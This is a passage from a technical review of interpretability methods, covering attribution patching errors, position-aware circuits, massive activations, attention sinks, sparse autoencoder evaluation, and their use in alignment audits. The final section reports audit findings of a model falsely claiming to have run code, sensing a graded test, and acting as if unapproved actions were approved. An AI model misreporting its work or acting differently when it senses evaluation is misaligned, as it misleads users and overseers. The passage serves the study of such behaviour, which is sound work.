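| B | 0 | 0 | 0 | +6 | 0 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| C | +2 | +2 | +2 | +2 | +2 | 10 | 10 | 2 |

Connection A has the strongest effects in the table, but they have opposite signs, so it comes last in a ranking by sum. Summing absolute values instead puts it first. Connection B still ranks below C, although its one effect is three times as large as any of C's. In a prompt of 20 tokens, C would score 40 and B would still score 6. Ranking by the largest single effect puts B above C, but it would undervalue a connection whose many small effects add up.

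If a circuit has to keep or remove a connection at all positions together, and the linear approximation holds, the plain sum correctly gives the effect of removing it. Removing A then changes the output by only 1, but that is a poor guide to whether the model uses A. As with pooled probe scores, the per-position scores still contain the information lost in the sum.

Averaging over examples can cancel scores in the same way. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery* points out that this average assumes one mechanism handles the whole task. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues take the absolute value of the score for each pair of prompts before averaging. This prevents cancellation between examples, but it would not prevent cancellation between positions if their scores had already been summed.

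To measure the effect in a real model, Haklay and colleagues ranked the connections of GPT-2 small on sentences like the one about John and Mary, once by absolute values and once by first adding signed scores over positions. Among the top 1% of connections, 17.1% of the entries in one list were missing from the other, compared with 3.9% when they used the same rule on different samples of the data. Among the top 10%, the figures were 12.1% and 2.3%.

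They tested for connections like C by comparing the sum of absolute values with the largest absolute value, and 17.5% of the top 1% differed. These figures show that the rule affects which connections a researcher keeps, although more than four-fifths of each list stayed the same. To find out which list is better, someone has to build the circuits and test them.

### Circuits that differ by position

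Haklay and colleagues therefore gave each connection a separate score at each position. They also added connections between positions, which run through the queries, keys and values of attention heads. To score one of these, the method replaces a query, key or value vector, recomputes the head's output, and multiplies the change by the gradient at that output. These additions make the graph much larger, with about 590,000 connections for GPT-2 small on an average prompt of this kind and 26 million for Llama-3-8B.

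Scores are hard to average by token position when sentences differ in length, because the fifth token of one may have a different role from the fifth token of another. A schema solves this by dividing every example into the same sequence of labelled spans. In sentences about how long an event lasted, "war" and "Black Plague" both belong to the subject span, although they differ in length. The method adds up the scores within each span, then averages these sums over the examples. The scores are still signed, so effects can cancel inside a span or between examples.

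A language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, can write and apply the schema, and it did better when the researchers marked the tokens with the largest gradients. In a task about years, it put all four digits of the starting year into one span without the marks, whereas the human schema separated the first two digits from the last two. With the marks, the automatic schemas gave circuits about as faithful as those from human schemas, and sometimes slightly more faithful. The spans must come in the same order in every example, so the researchers had to split the sentences about John and Mary into two sets, depending on which name came first.

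Each circuit was judged by how often it predicted the same next token as the full model when everything outside the circuit was replaced. In both GPT-2 small and Llama-3-8B, position-aware circuits reached high agreement at much smaller sizes than circuits that ignored position. On the task about years, they needed orders of magnitude fewer connections. Part of this reduction is automatic, because a circuit that ignores position has to include a connection at every position even if it is needed at only one. Position-aware circuits also show where each connection acts, which an explanation often requires. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) uses the method for this reason, to study models that grade text by comparing separate passages.

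### Less cancellation in a copying task

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) later found less cancellation in five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The models had to continue a repeated sequence, predicting "D" after "A B C D … A B C". The researchers scored each connection at each position, then added each connection's scores across positions. The total size of these sums was 87% to 93% of the total size of the individual scores, so 7% to 13% cancelled.

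The copying task offers few opportunities for cancellation. Every prompt has the same template, and the original and counterfactual prompts are identical until the sequence repeats, so the scores at the first 17 positions are exactly zero. The last of the remaining five positions has 64% to 74% of the total. In the sentences that Haklay and colleagues used, by contrast, the counterfactual replaces all the names, starting with the second word, so almost every position can have a nonzero score. Concentration at the last position is only part of the explanation. If the other four positions had always opposed it, more than half of the total would have cancelled. Most connections in the copying task seem to push the output in the same direction wherever they act.

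The two results also measure different things. The 7% to 13% is a share of the total score, which the strongest connections dominate, while the 17.1% is a share of the entries in a ranking. A few connections could lose nearly all their score, as A does in the table, without changing the total much. The copying result is a good reason not to assume cancellation is severe in every task, but it doesn't show that a particular connection is unaffected.

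### When the softmax has no gradient

A score can also be near zero at every position because the gradient is near zero. Suppose an attention head splits its weight between two positions. The weight on the first is 1/(1 + e⁻ᵈ), where d is the first position's attention score minus the second's. d is 10 in the original prompt and −2 with the query from the counterfactual prompt. Patching in that query moves the weight from 0.99995 to 0.12, a change of −0.88.

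But the curve is almost flat at d = 10, where its slope is 0.000045. Multiplying this by the change in d, which is −12, gives an estimate of −0.0005, about 1,600 times too small. The softmax is saturated: one position already has nearly all the weight, so a small change in the attention scores barely changes the weights. A head that attends almost entirely to one position can therefore appear not to matter. Unlike cancellation, this error can't be corrected by adding up the attribution scores differently, because the effect is missing from the scores themselves. QK attribution avoids the problem by explaining the attention scores before the softmax, but it doesn't measure their effect on the output.

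Starting from the counterfactual prompt, where the slope is 0.105, gives an estimate of 1.26 for a true change of 0.88. An overestimate does less harm than an underestimate, because researchers can patch the top-scoring components exactly and discard the false positives. Using both starting points would catch this head, but it would miss one that moves nearly all its attention from one position to the other, since the curve is flat at both ends.

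In 2024, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues proposed a correction that puts the new query or key into the head, recomputes the softmax exactly, and uses the gradient only for what happens afterwards. Correcting all queries and keys takes less compute than two extra forward runs. On a prompt about which country Barcelona is in, plain attribution patching ranked many of Pythia-12B's queries and keys low even though their true effects were large, and the correction removed most of these errors. The position-aware method of Haklay and colleagues also recomputes the softmax when it replaces a query or key, which protects it from the same kind of error.

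The 2024 paper also addresses a kind of cancellation unrelated to position. A component can affect the output both directly and through later layers. If the direct effect is +10 and the indirect effect is −9, the total is 1. If the gradient overestimates the indirect effect by 10%, the estimated total falls to 0.1. The paper's fix is to block the gradient through one layer at a time and average the absolute values of the results, which requires an extra backward pass for each layer. This recovered neurons whose direct effects were more than 5 and 12 times their total effects. The benefit was smaller over many prompts, because the near-cancellation tends to depend on the particular prompt.

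### Newer corrections

Many newer methods use gradients from several points instead of one. *Beyond Patching* describes a widely used version, EAP-IG, which averages the gradient along a straight line between the input embeddings of the two prompts. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, instead add a second-order term, which accounts for how the gradient itself changes:

m(a + δ) − m(a) ≈ ∇m · δ + ½ δᵀHδ

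Here a is the activation, δ is the change in it, m is the measure of the output and H is the matrix of second derivatives. Computing the extra term takes only one more backward pass. For large changes, the method divides δ into several steps and repeats the calculation at each.

Applied to the example head, with the changes made directly to d, the methods give these results:

| Method | Estimated change in the weight |
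|---|---|
| Gradient at the original prompt | −0.0005 |
| With second-order term, one step | −0.004 |
| With second-order term, five steps | −1.01 |
| Average gradient at ten points | −0.81 |
| Recomputed softmax | −0.88 (exact) |

Evaluating the gradient somewhere between the two prompts helps, but adding a second-order term alone doesn't, because the curve is so flat that its second derivative is also close to zero. Recomputing the softmax is exact in this example because nothing else is nonlinear. In a real model, the changed output passes through later layers with their own softmaxes, and the 2024 correction still treats those as linear.

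When Zhang and Wang patch the outputs of heads and the inputs of neurons, they find that these later layers cause most of the error. For example, one GPT-2 head that detects repeated names had the 7th largest true effect but ranked 27th by attribution patching. The second-order term moved it up to 12th. The table shows the average error for the five components with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects.

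| Model and task | Attribution patching | Second-order, one step | Second-order, five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, choosing a name | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, choosing a name | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% |
| Pythia-410M, choosing a name | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, recalling facts | 53.2% | 50.5% | 48.7% |
| Gemma-2-9B, recalling facts | 60.8% | 57.0% | 56.9% |

The correction works well for choosing names in two of the models, but hardly at all for recalling facts. On Gemma-2-9B, the error barely changed between one step and five, though in theory it should shrink quickly as the number of steps grows. Most of the remaining error therefore probably has another source. Averaging gradients separately for each head did about as well as the five-step method on the smaller models, but would take about 25 GPU-days per task on an 8-billion-parameter model.

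Zhang and Wang also check whether an estimate is reliable by dividing the size of the second-order term by the size of the original estimate. They treat the estimate as suspect if the ratio is above 0.3. The ratio for the example head is 6. On Pythia-410M, this threshold flagged 89% of the components whose estimates were wrong by more than half, but only 36% of the components it flagged were that far off. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026) instead uses exact patches of a few components to correct the estimates for the rest.

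Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka attribution*, learn the ranking by trial instead. At each training step, their method picks a random number k, mostly keeps the k components with the highest scores, and partly or wholly replaces the others with their counterfactual values. It then adjusts the scores to bring the output closer to the original answer. The gradients come from many mixtures of the two prompts, and the components change together, so the method can learn from their interactions. It came first on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark leaderboard, with a score of 5.6 against 1.95 for the runner-up.

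That margin is hard to interpret because a higher score doesn't always mean a closer match to the full model. The benchmark compares the circuit's preference for the right answer with the full model's, and the circuit's can be larger by any amount. The benchmark also gives each connection one score for all positions, so the winning method can find a good set of connections without showing where in the text each one acts.

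### Better scores and missing components

More accurate scores don't guarantee a better circuit. At the same number of connections, circuits that Bayat Makou and colleagues built from the highest EAP-IG scores kept 2% to 15% of the accuracy of the four larger Pythia models. Circuits from ACDC, a slower method that removes connections after testing them with actual patches, kept 79% to 99%. Part of the gap may be because the highest-scoring connections don't necessarily form a working path.

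Tests of a circuit can also mislead. When Bayat Makou and colleagues kept all the outgoing connections of each selected component instead of only the selected connections, apparent accuracy rose by up to 85 percentage points. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) found that faithfulness scores were sometimes higher for the worse of two circuits, even when both were the same size and came from the same method. In one setting, choosing the higher-scoring circuit in such cases lowered performance on new examples by an average of 11.75 percentage points.

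The survey *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026) recommends treating attribution rankings as proposals and confirming them by intervening on the circuit that remains. This exposes components that scored too high but is less useful for those that scored near zero, because they never enter the circuit. If the circuit performs badly, something is missing, but the test doesn't identify it.

To check the low-scoring components, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues patch random subsets of them together and compare the results with and without each component. This gives an upper limit, at a chosen level of confidence, on the largest effect that the ranking has missed. The calculation assumes that effects roughly add up, which isn't true when some heads compensate for others, as later heads did in the "Aunt Sally" example when the researchers changed earlier ones. Even an exact patch of a single head can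 then show almost no effect, although the model normally relies on that head.

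## Rare, very large activations

Most language models contain a few activations that are hundreds or thousands of times larger than the rest. These massive activations can dominate variance explained and the importance of individual features, the two measures that researchers use most to judge a sparse autoencoder (SAE). Attribution scores can also mislead, because a component with a score near zero can still matter and one with a very large score may reveal little about what the model represents.

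### How massive activations arise

*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) traces massive activations through Llama and Qwen models. One or two layers near the start of the network write extreme values into a few dimensions at a few positions. These values persist because each later layer only adds to the residual stream, and the middle layers add values a hundred to a thousand times smaller in those dimensions. Near the end, one or a few layers cancel the extreme values by adding values of similar size and opposite sign. In Qwen3 8B, the MLP in layer 7 of 36 writes the extreme values and the last two layers remove them.

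The MLP acts as an amplifier. For each affected dimension, its output is roughly

λ(s · x)²

where x is the activation after the model has rescaled it to a fixed length, s is a trigger direction of length one, and λ is large. In a model with activations of 4,096 entries, the rescaled length is 64. An activation that points exactly along s gives (s · x)² = 4,096, while one that points in a random direction gives about 1. All the affected dimensions have nearly the same trigger direction, so they become large together and in nearly fixed proportions.

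The formula depends on treating one nonlinear step in the MLP as leaving its input unchanged. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that this approximation is valid for only a few models, and that the value of one dimension of the MLP's input determines whether massive activations appear. The two accounts give different triggers, but both attribute the large values to an early MLP. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) also found that massive activations emerge abruptly in one layer and then keep a stable direction.

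Massive activations occur almost only at the first position and at delimiters such as full stops and newlines. The first token can attend only to itself, so early attention layers apply the same linear transformation to it in every prompt. This transformation turns its activation towards the trigger direction. In the seven models that Sun and colleagues tested, at least 98.4% of vocabulary entries produced a massive activation when they came first, but they rarely did so at later positions. Delimiters attend mostly to themselves in the early layers, so they go through much the same transformation.

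### From large values to attention sinks

Current models rescale each activation before the attention heads use it. Suppose an activation has 4,096 entries, one equal to 1,000 and the others around 1. Its length is about 1,002, and rescaling it to a length of 64 leaves the large entry at 63.9 and shrinks the others to about 0.06. Two activations with the same large entry are almost identical after rescaling, even if they come from different tokens. The heads can then learn queries that match this nearly constant vector, which makes its position an attention sink.

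A sink is useful because a head's attention weights must add up to one, even when no earlier token is relevant. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (Rizwan, Salam and Uddin, 2026) cites a 15-billion-parameter model in which the first token received 46.7% of the attention on average, and 83% in one layer.

Massive activations and sinks usually occur together, but neither requires the other. Sun and colleagues trained models with 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens and changed one aspect of the design or training at a time. The table includes perplexity, which measures prediction error (lower is better), and the sink ratio, which measures how common sinks are.

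| Change | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Also rescale the output of each attention layer and MLP | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| The same, but rescale attention's input only for queries and keys | 10.0 | 42.0% | 92 |
| Add a gate that can reduce each head's output | 10.1 | 6.4% | 186 |
| Train only on predictions at positions 1,024 to 4,096 | 10.1 | 13.0% | 38,470 |

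Rescaling the outputs made the largest activation about 7 times smaller. Combining this with rescaling attention's input only for queries and keys made it about 40 times smaller than in the unchanged model. Sinks remained almost as common in both cases. Training only on later positions made sinks much rarer but the largest activation ten times larger. Gates, which depend on the current activation, removed most of both. This suggests that sinks are a substitute for an off switch, and that a model no longer needs them once its heads can reduce their own output.

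Earlier work that Rizwan and colleagues describe also separated large activations from attention to the first token. Gating each head separately cut attention to the first token from 46.7% to 4.8% and the largest activation from about 1,053 to 94. A single gate shared by all heads also reduced the activations, but 30.1% of attention still went to the first token. Rizwan and colleagues could not reproduce the effect of gating in their own models, which have only about a million parameters, so the effect may depend on scale.

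### Content or regulation

In a language model, the first token can't attend to anything that follows it. If every text begins with the same start marker, the marker's activation is always the same and carries no information about the text. Experiments also suggest that a token's meaning is unimportant to where sinks form. *Attention Needs to Focus* (2026) inserted a fixed token into the text during pre-training and found that the sink returned to the first token when the inserted token was more than about 16 tokens from the start. The paper concludes that sinks are "semantic-agnostic".

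Models nevertheless depend on the large values. Massive activations are so different from the rest that they largely determine the direction along which a model's activations vary most, called the first principal component or dominant direction. Delisle and Tan replaced each activation's component along this direction with its average over all tokens. In Llama-3.1-8B, the prediction loss rose from 2.60 to 4.61. When they used the average for each position instead, the loss stayed at 2.60. Llama therefore needs the large value, but that value can be the same for every text.

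In Qwen-2.5-7B, the loss rose from 2.58 to 8.44, and using position averages reduced it only to 4.44, probably because some of Qwen's massive activations occur at different positions in different texts. Even in Qwen, the dominant direction contributes little to what a probe can learn. When Delisle and Tan trained probes for sentiment, emotion and news topic on eight models, removing the direction from the activations changed average accuracy by less than 0.2 percentage points.

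Some researchers object to calling sinks inactive. *Contribution Weights* (2026) found that the vectors heads copy from sinks are small but tend to point against those from meaningful tokens. Setting the sink vectors to zero in Llama-8B made predictions worse. *On the Nature of Attention Sink that Shapes Decoding Strategy in Omni-LLMs* (2026) describes the sink's contribution in multimodal models as a shared bias added to every token's output, and reports that adding information to sink tokens improved performance. Both findings are compatible with the idea that sinks mainly regulate attention, because a constant vector can affect every prediction without carrying information about a particular text.

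Delimiters are a harder case. Decoding experiments by McCoy and colleagues showed that a full stop can hold a readable summary of its sentence. A full stop can also have a massive activation, and rescaling then makes the summary much harder for attention to read, although it remains in the residual stream. An analyst who dismisses every such position as a sink could miss real content.

Vision models give clearer evidence that these positions can carry content. They divide an image into patches, and because every patch can usually attend to every other, a patch with a massive activation can collect information from the whole image. A 2024 study that Delisle and Tan cited found that models reuse uninformative background patches for internal computation. To prevent this, the study added blank tokens, called registers, where the model can store intermediate results instead. *Text Template Tokens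 Are Implicit Semantic Registers in Diffusion Transformers* (2026) found that the fixed template text around a user's prompt plays a similar role in image generators. This text absorbs attention and also helps convey the prompt's meaning.

In *Artifacts and Attention Sinks*, Lu, Liao and colleagues (2025) found only two or three tokens with massive activations per image in two widely used vision models. When they masked these tokens, others developed massive activations instead, in a roughly fixed order. The models therefore don't depend on any particular patch to serve as an attention sink, and removing one sink may have little effect because another takes over.

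### Why variance explained can mislead

Let w be the share of the variance in activations that lies along the dominant direction. Across the ten language models that Delisle and Tan studied, w ranged from about 70% to 99.9% in the middle layers. An SAE's unexplained variance is a weighted average of its errors along this direction and outside it:

E_total = w · E_dominant + (1 − w) · E_rest

Each E is the share of the variance in that part that the SAE fails to reproduce. An SAE reconstructs the dominant direction almost perfectly, because errors there would be so costly. With E_dominant close to zero, the equation becomes

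E_rest ≈ E_total / (1 − w)

The error in everything else is therefore about 1/(1 − w) times the reported error, or about 10 times when w = 0.9 and 100 times when w = 0.99.

For Qwen-2.5-7B, w is 0.99888, so out of every 100,000 units of variance, 99,888 lie along the dominant direction and 112 lie elsewhere. The SAE fails to explain only 37 of the 100,000 units, so its variance explained is 99.96%. But almost all of those 37 units are among the 112, so the SAE misses 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction, about 890 times the reported error of 0.037%.

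| Model | Variance along the dominant direction | Variance explained, as reported | Variance explained in the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 99.96% | 67.0% |
| GPT-2 | 96.9% | 99.6% | 85.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.7% | 99.2% | 74.5% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 95.5% | 98.7% | 71.6% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 77.6% | 95.3% | 79.2% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 69.3% | 93.3% | 78.3% |

Of the six SAEs, Qwen's has the highest reported variance explained but does worst outside the dominant direction. Gemma-2-9B's has the lowest reported score but does better outside that direction than the SAEs for Qwen, Llama and Pythia. Ranking SAEs for different models by variance explained can therefore give the wrong order.

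The same thing happens in a vision model. In DINOv2-base, an SAE missed 1.3% of all the variance but 34.3% of the variance outside the dominant direction. In a version of the model with registers, the dominant direction held only 4% of the variance. The reported error rose from 1.3% to 42.8%, while the error outside the dominant direction rose only from 34.3% to 44.1%. Most of the rise in reported error occurred because the dominant direction, which had been easy to reconstruct, no longer made up much of the variance.

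### Why the most important features don't recur

Researchers often rank SAE features by how much the model's loss rises when they set each feature to zero. Delisle and Tan found that the top-ranked features in GPT-2 were less likely than random ones to recur when they trained SAEs on the same activations from different random starting points. They counted a feature as recurring if another run had a feature whose direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with it. An average of 47 of the 50 most important features failed to recur, compared with about 27 of 50 features picked at random.

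The explanation is that an SAE can rebuild the dominant direction in many different ways. Let v be this direction and u any direction perpendicular to it. An SAE could use a single feature along v, or it could use two tilted features,

d₁ = v cos θ + u sin θ and d₂ = v cos θ − u sin θ

When d₁ and d₂ have the same value, their u parts cancel and only v remains. If θ is 60°, each contains half of v, so giving both a value of 1,000 produces 1,000v. Another training run may tilt its features towards a different direction, u′. The features from the two runs then have a cosine similarity of cos² 60° = 0.25, far below 0.7, although both pairs reconstruct v exactly.

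Setting d₂ to zero leaves 1,000d₁, or 500v + 866u. The component along u is now 866 when it should be zero, and ordinary activations may be small in that direction. This can do a lot of damage and make d₂ appear very important, but the damage occurs mainly because d₂ no longer cancels the u component of d₁. Removing both features would leave nothing along u.

Real SAEs spread the dominant direction over more than two features. Delisle and Tan found between 38 and 106 partly aligned features per model, about 1% of all active ones, and at most 2.6% of these recurred. To test the explanation, they removed only the part of each top feature that lay outside the dominant direction. In four models, this did 88% to 100% as much damage as removing the whole feature, even though the SAE reconstructed the dominant direction as before.

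Part of the instability comes from setting features to zero. When the researchers instead replaced each nonzero value with another value the same feature takes when it fires, 83% of GPT-2's top 50 recurred, but only 27.5% of Pythia-1.4B's did. This replacement therefore doesn't solve the problem in every model.

### Three repairs

In most of their experiments, Delisle and Tan used a type of SAE that limits the number of active features but not the size of their values. Two tilted features can therefore be as good as one aligned feature, provided the SAE has room for both. A penalty on the sum of the values favors the aligned feature, which needs a value of 1,000 to rebuild 1,000v, while the tilted pair needs a total of 2,000. In GPT-2, adding such a penalty raised the share of the top 50 that recurred from 6.4% to 94.9% and changed sparsity and reconstruction error by less than 1%. Older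 SAEs that use this penalty as their main sparsity term had recurrence rates of 95% to 100% in all eight models tested.

However, a stable ranking can still be uninformative. With the penalty, the features partly aligned with the dominant direction became mostly the same in every run, but they still made up 73% of GPT-2's top 50, and their total number grew from 65 to about 1,300. An analyst reading the top of the list would still see mainly the dominant direction.

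The other two repairs take this direction out of the ranking. In one, which Delisle and Tan call bypass, they subtract the dominant component from each activation, train the SAE on what remains, and add the component back to the output. Bypass raised recurrence among the top 50 features from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5% in the models where important features had recurred less often than average. It also reduced the error outside the dominant direction, by 33.9% for Qwen and by 0.8% to 4.9% for the others. With bypass, replacing Qwen's activations with the SAE's reconstructions harmed its predictions 44% less.

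Bypass helps most at tokens with massive activations. At these tokens in Qwen, a standard SAE used 63 of its 64 active features on the dominant direction, leaving one for everything else. Bypass reduced the remaining error there by 88%, compared with 15% at ordinary tokens. If some of these tokens are delimiters that summarise earlier text, a standard SAE is worst at representing the tokens that carry those summaries.

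The third repair filters the feature ranking of an existing SAE, so it requires no training. It removes every feature whose squared cosine similarity with the dominant direction is at least 0.01, which excludes 0.7% to 3.9% of active features. Of the new top 50 features, 77.5% to 96% recur. The repair fixes the ranking but doesn't change the SAE's reconstruction.

Delisle and Tan also checked whether the corrected rankings select more useful features. They chose five features from the top 50 of each ranking and edited them to make a model switch between "is" and "are" when the subject of a sentence changed between singular and plural. With the original rankings, the edits never worked in GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B or Qwen. Once they removed the aligned features from the rankings, the edits worked 9.0%, 31.9% and 4.2% of the time, respectively. In Gemma-2-2B, the edits worked 64% to 65% of the time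 with either ranking.

The average accuracy of small probes differed by less than one percentage point between features from standard and bypass SAEs in every model. Much of the information was therefore already in the standard features, but the large values had hidden it in the ranking.

### Where the effect is weaker

Delisle and Tan's SAEs are small, with between 2,048 and 32,768 features. Each was trained on 5 million activations, whereas Bricken and colleagues used 8 billion for a much smaller model. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), SAEs trained on 5 million tokens recovered much of the reconstruction quality and behaviour of SAEs trained on 500 million, but the share of features that recurred across runs kept rising with more data. Delisle and Tan's variance results are therefore more likely than their recurrence rates to hold for large SAEs. They found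 that doubling the dictionary size did not reduce the number of partly aligned features in GPT-2, but they did not test dictionaries with hundreds of thousands of features.

Their texts were also short, at most 128 tokens, so first tokens made up an unusually large share of the data. On a released SAE for Pythia-160M, the error outside the dominant direction was 8.1 times the reported error in texts of 128 tokens, but only 1.5 times in texts of 2,049 tokens. The distortion should therefore be smaller in long documents wherever massive activations occur mainly at the start.

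The effect is smaller where the dominant direction holds less of the variance. In the two Gemma models, 87% and 92% of the top 50 features recurred without any correction. In the final layer of Pythia-1.4B, where that direction held only 11% of the variance, 96% recurred. Repairing the ranking also does little for the rest of the dictionary. Even with bypass, only 44% to 68% of all features recurred, so most of the disagreement between SAEs has other causes.

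The problem is smaller in most released dictionaries than in the ones Delisle and Tan trained. The typical error outside the dominant direction was only 1.02 to 1.05 times the reported error for Gemma Scope, Llama Scope and OpenAI's GPT-2 SAEs, though it was 2.1 times for Gemma Scope 2. The low ratios are partly due to how the data is prepared. OpenAI's SAEs rescale every activation before encoding it, and when Delisle and Tan measured the same GPT-2 dictionary on the original scale, the ratio rose from 1.03 to 10.9.

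In Llama-3.1-8B, leaving out the first position solves most of the problem, cutting the dominant direction's share of the variance from 97% to 3%. But this works only if each text begins with Llama's start marker; otherwise the share is still 91% after the first position is left out. Leaving out the first position also works in GPT-2, but it hardly helps in Pythia-1.4B, where the share falls from 96% to 92%, or in Qwen-2.5-7B, where it stays at 99.7%.

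### Leaving tokens out of training

Massive activations cause so much trouble that developers often exclude them from an SAE's training data. Gemma Scope and Llama Scope leave out the special tokens that mark the start and end of a text. Qwen Scope, a set of SAEs for Qwen models, instead leaves out activations of extreme size, without stating the cutoff. Delisle and Tan tried cutoffs of 5, 10 and 20 times the median size, and each removed about 0.8% of activations in the early and middle layers.

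An SAE trained this way can fail badly on the activations it never saw. For one Qwen Scope SAE in layer 7, the error on all tokens was 102% of the variance, slightly worse than always predicting the average activation. Without the extreme 0.8%, it was 24%. Delisle and Tan also trained their own SAEs on filtered data and then substituted the reconstructions for the activations at all tokens:

| Model | Loss with standard SAE | Loss with SAE trained on filtered data | Loss with bypass SAE |
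|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 4.11 | 5.32 | 4.11 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 3.20 | 3.50 | 3.18 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 2.50 | 2.87 | 2.46 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 3.04 | 3.77 | 3.04 |

Filtering also helped little on ordinary tokens. It slightly reduced the error outside the dominant direction for GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B and Gemma-2-2B, but raised it from 27.8% to 34.3% for Qwen. Bypass reduced this error in all four models and still covered every position.

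Users of a filtered SAE can avoid the damage by leaving the model's own activations in place at the excluded positions, but the analysis then omits those positions. This loses no information at a start marker, where the activation is always the same. Excluding positions by activation size is riskier because it can remove delimiters. If the cutoff is unstated, an auditor also can't tell which positions the SAE was meant to cover.

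Filtering out extreme activations can make an SAE look worse on the standard measure. For a Qwen Scope SAE in layer 18, excluding them from the test raised the reported error from 22.5% to 32.9%, but lowered the error outside the dominant direction from about 21 times the variance to 34% of it.

### Concepts too rare to get a feature

Massive activations occur at few positions but are so large that they dominate an average. By contrast, concepts that seldom appear in an SAE's training text contribute too little to the average error for the SAE to learn them. Suppose two features reduce the squared error by the same amount each time they fire, but one fires on one token in a thousand and the other on one in a million. Over the whole training set, the first removes a thousand times as much error, so training an SAE with a limited number of features will favour it.

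SAEs also learn rare features more slowly. According to *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026), if an isolated feature is active with probability ρ, the average training signal for its direction is proportional to ρ. The paper proposes a training method that divides out this factor. It tests recovery on artificial data with 16,384 known features and an SAE of the same size, and scores detection of the rarest quarter of features separately. Researchers need artificial data for this because nobody has a complete list of the concepts a real language model represents.

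Larger dictionaries recover rarer concepts, but they also need enough examples of those concepts. A concept that appears once per million tokens would have about five examples in Delisle and Tan's training data. They trained their SAEs on those data roughly 16 times over, but repetition doesn't add new contexts. *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data* (2026) therefore treats the number of different activations and the total number used in training, including repeats, as separate variables. Selecting more varied data may not be a simple solution, because *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* found that it shifted training towards large activations. It often improved scores for automatic feature labels, but random sampling was better for reconstruction.

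*Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) gives an example of a missing feature. It matched SAE features to labelled attributes of birds in photographs. For "purple underparts", none of the four images retrieved with the matched feature showed the attribute, which the paper explains by the small number of such birds in the data. It also found that scores for untrained SAEs rose steadily with dictionary size. A larger dictionary can therefore appear to cover more concepts only because it offers more chances for an accidental match.

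Rarity doesn't make every feature unreliable. *C²R* (2026) examined 26 features for the first letters of words in an SAE for Gemma-2-2B. The SAE was trained with a method meant to reduce absorption, in which a more specific feature takes over part of another feature's role. Features for rare letters such as Q, J and X had absorption rates below 0.1, no worse than those for common letters such as C and S. But even rare letters begin many words in ordinary text, so this result is weak evidence about concepts that appear only a few times in the training data.

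Rare concepts can go unnoticed in rankings even when they have features. Delisle and Tan left out features that fired on fewer than about one token in a thousand, then measured importance on roughly 33,000 tokens. A feature that fires once per million tokens would probably not have fired in that sample. A probe avoids this problem because researchers can write as many training examples as they need, but only for a concept they have already thought to look for.

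## What these gaps mean for an audit

An alignment audit looks for behaviours or goals that a model's developers did not intend and may never have imagined. Auditors can't rely only on probes for concepts they have already named, so they also use tools that describe whatever the activations contain.

### Tools and texts in current audits

Developers often release a new model with a system card, which describes their tests and results. Anthropic's 2026 cards show how quickly tests of a model's internals have changed. For Claude Opus 4.6, in February, Anthropic experimented with SAE features, attribution graphs and activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Anthropic's tests in the April card for Claude Mythos Preview also relied on an SAE. According to *White-Box Interpretability*, a summary of that work, the SAE covered one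 layer about two-thirds of the way through the model. Researchers used gradient attribution to select features, then read their labels, such as "security bypass" and "avoiding suspicion".

By July, Anthropic's investigators were using a natural language autoencoder (NLA), which describes an activation in ordinary sentences. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) build an NLA from two language models. One turns an activation h into text, and the other turns the text back into an activation ĥ. Training rewards the pair for making ‖h − ĥ‖² small. The reconstructions explain about 60% to 80% of the variance in the activations. Like an SAE, an NLA reads one position at a time, but a sentence can express a relation that an analyst would have to guess from a list of feature labels.

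Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) describes this use in detail. A Claude-based investigator used an NLA to read transcripts that behavioural monitoring had already flagged as concerning, and looked for places where the readouts differed from what the model had written or went beyond it. Most of the transcripts and all of the activations came from an early snapshot of the model. Claude then grouped the findings, and people reviewed the groups.

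In one coding session, the model could not run code but wrote that its second strategy for a game had won "in my runs". The readouts at those tokens described the model as "inventing a narrative of having run the experiment". In a long simulated conversation with a user who had come to depend on the model, readouts at several positions described the exchange as a graded exercise, although neither the prompts nor the replies mentioned a grader. Other readouts suggested that the model knew it was breaking a rule, or that it treated an action as approved when the user had not approved it. Anthropic concluded that these issues matched those in earlier models and that none raised a significant misalignment concern.

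The coding example supports reading single positions, but less strongly than it appears to. Whether the model had run any code depends on the whole session, yet this information appeared in the readouts at a few tokens, which could happen if attention had copied a summary forward. The weakness is that an NLA returns a fluent description whether or not every part of it is true. Anthropic acknowledges that it can't check an explanation directly, since nobody knows what an activation encodes. The reconstruction error tests the whole text, not each claim in it. A more convincing example is an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 that sometimes answered English questions in other languages. NLAs helped researchers find the training data responsible, which they could examine directly.

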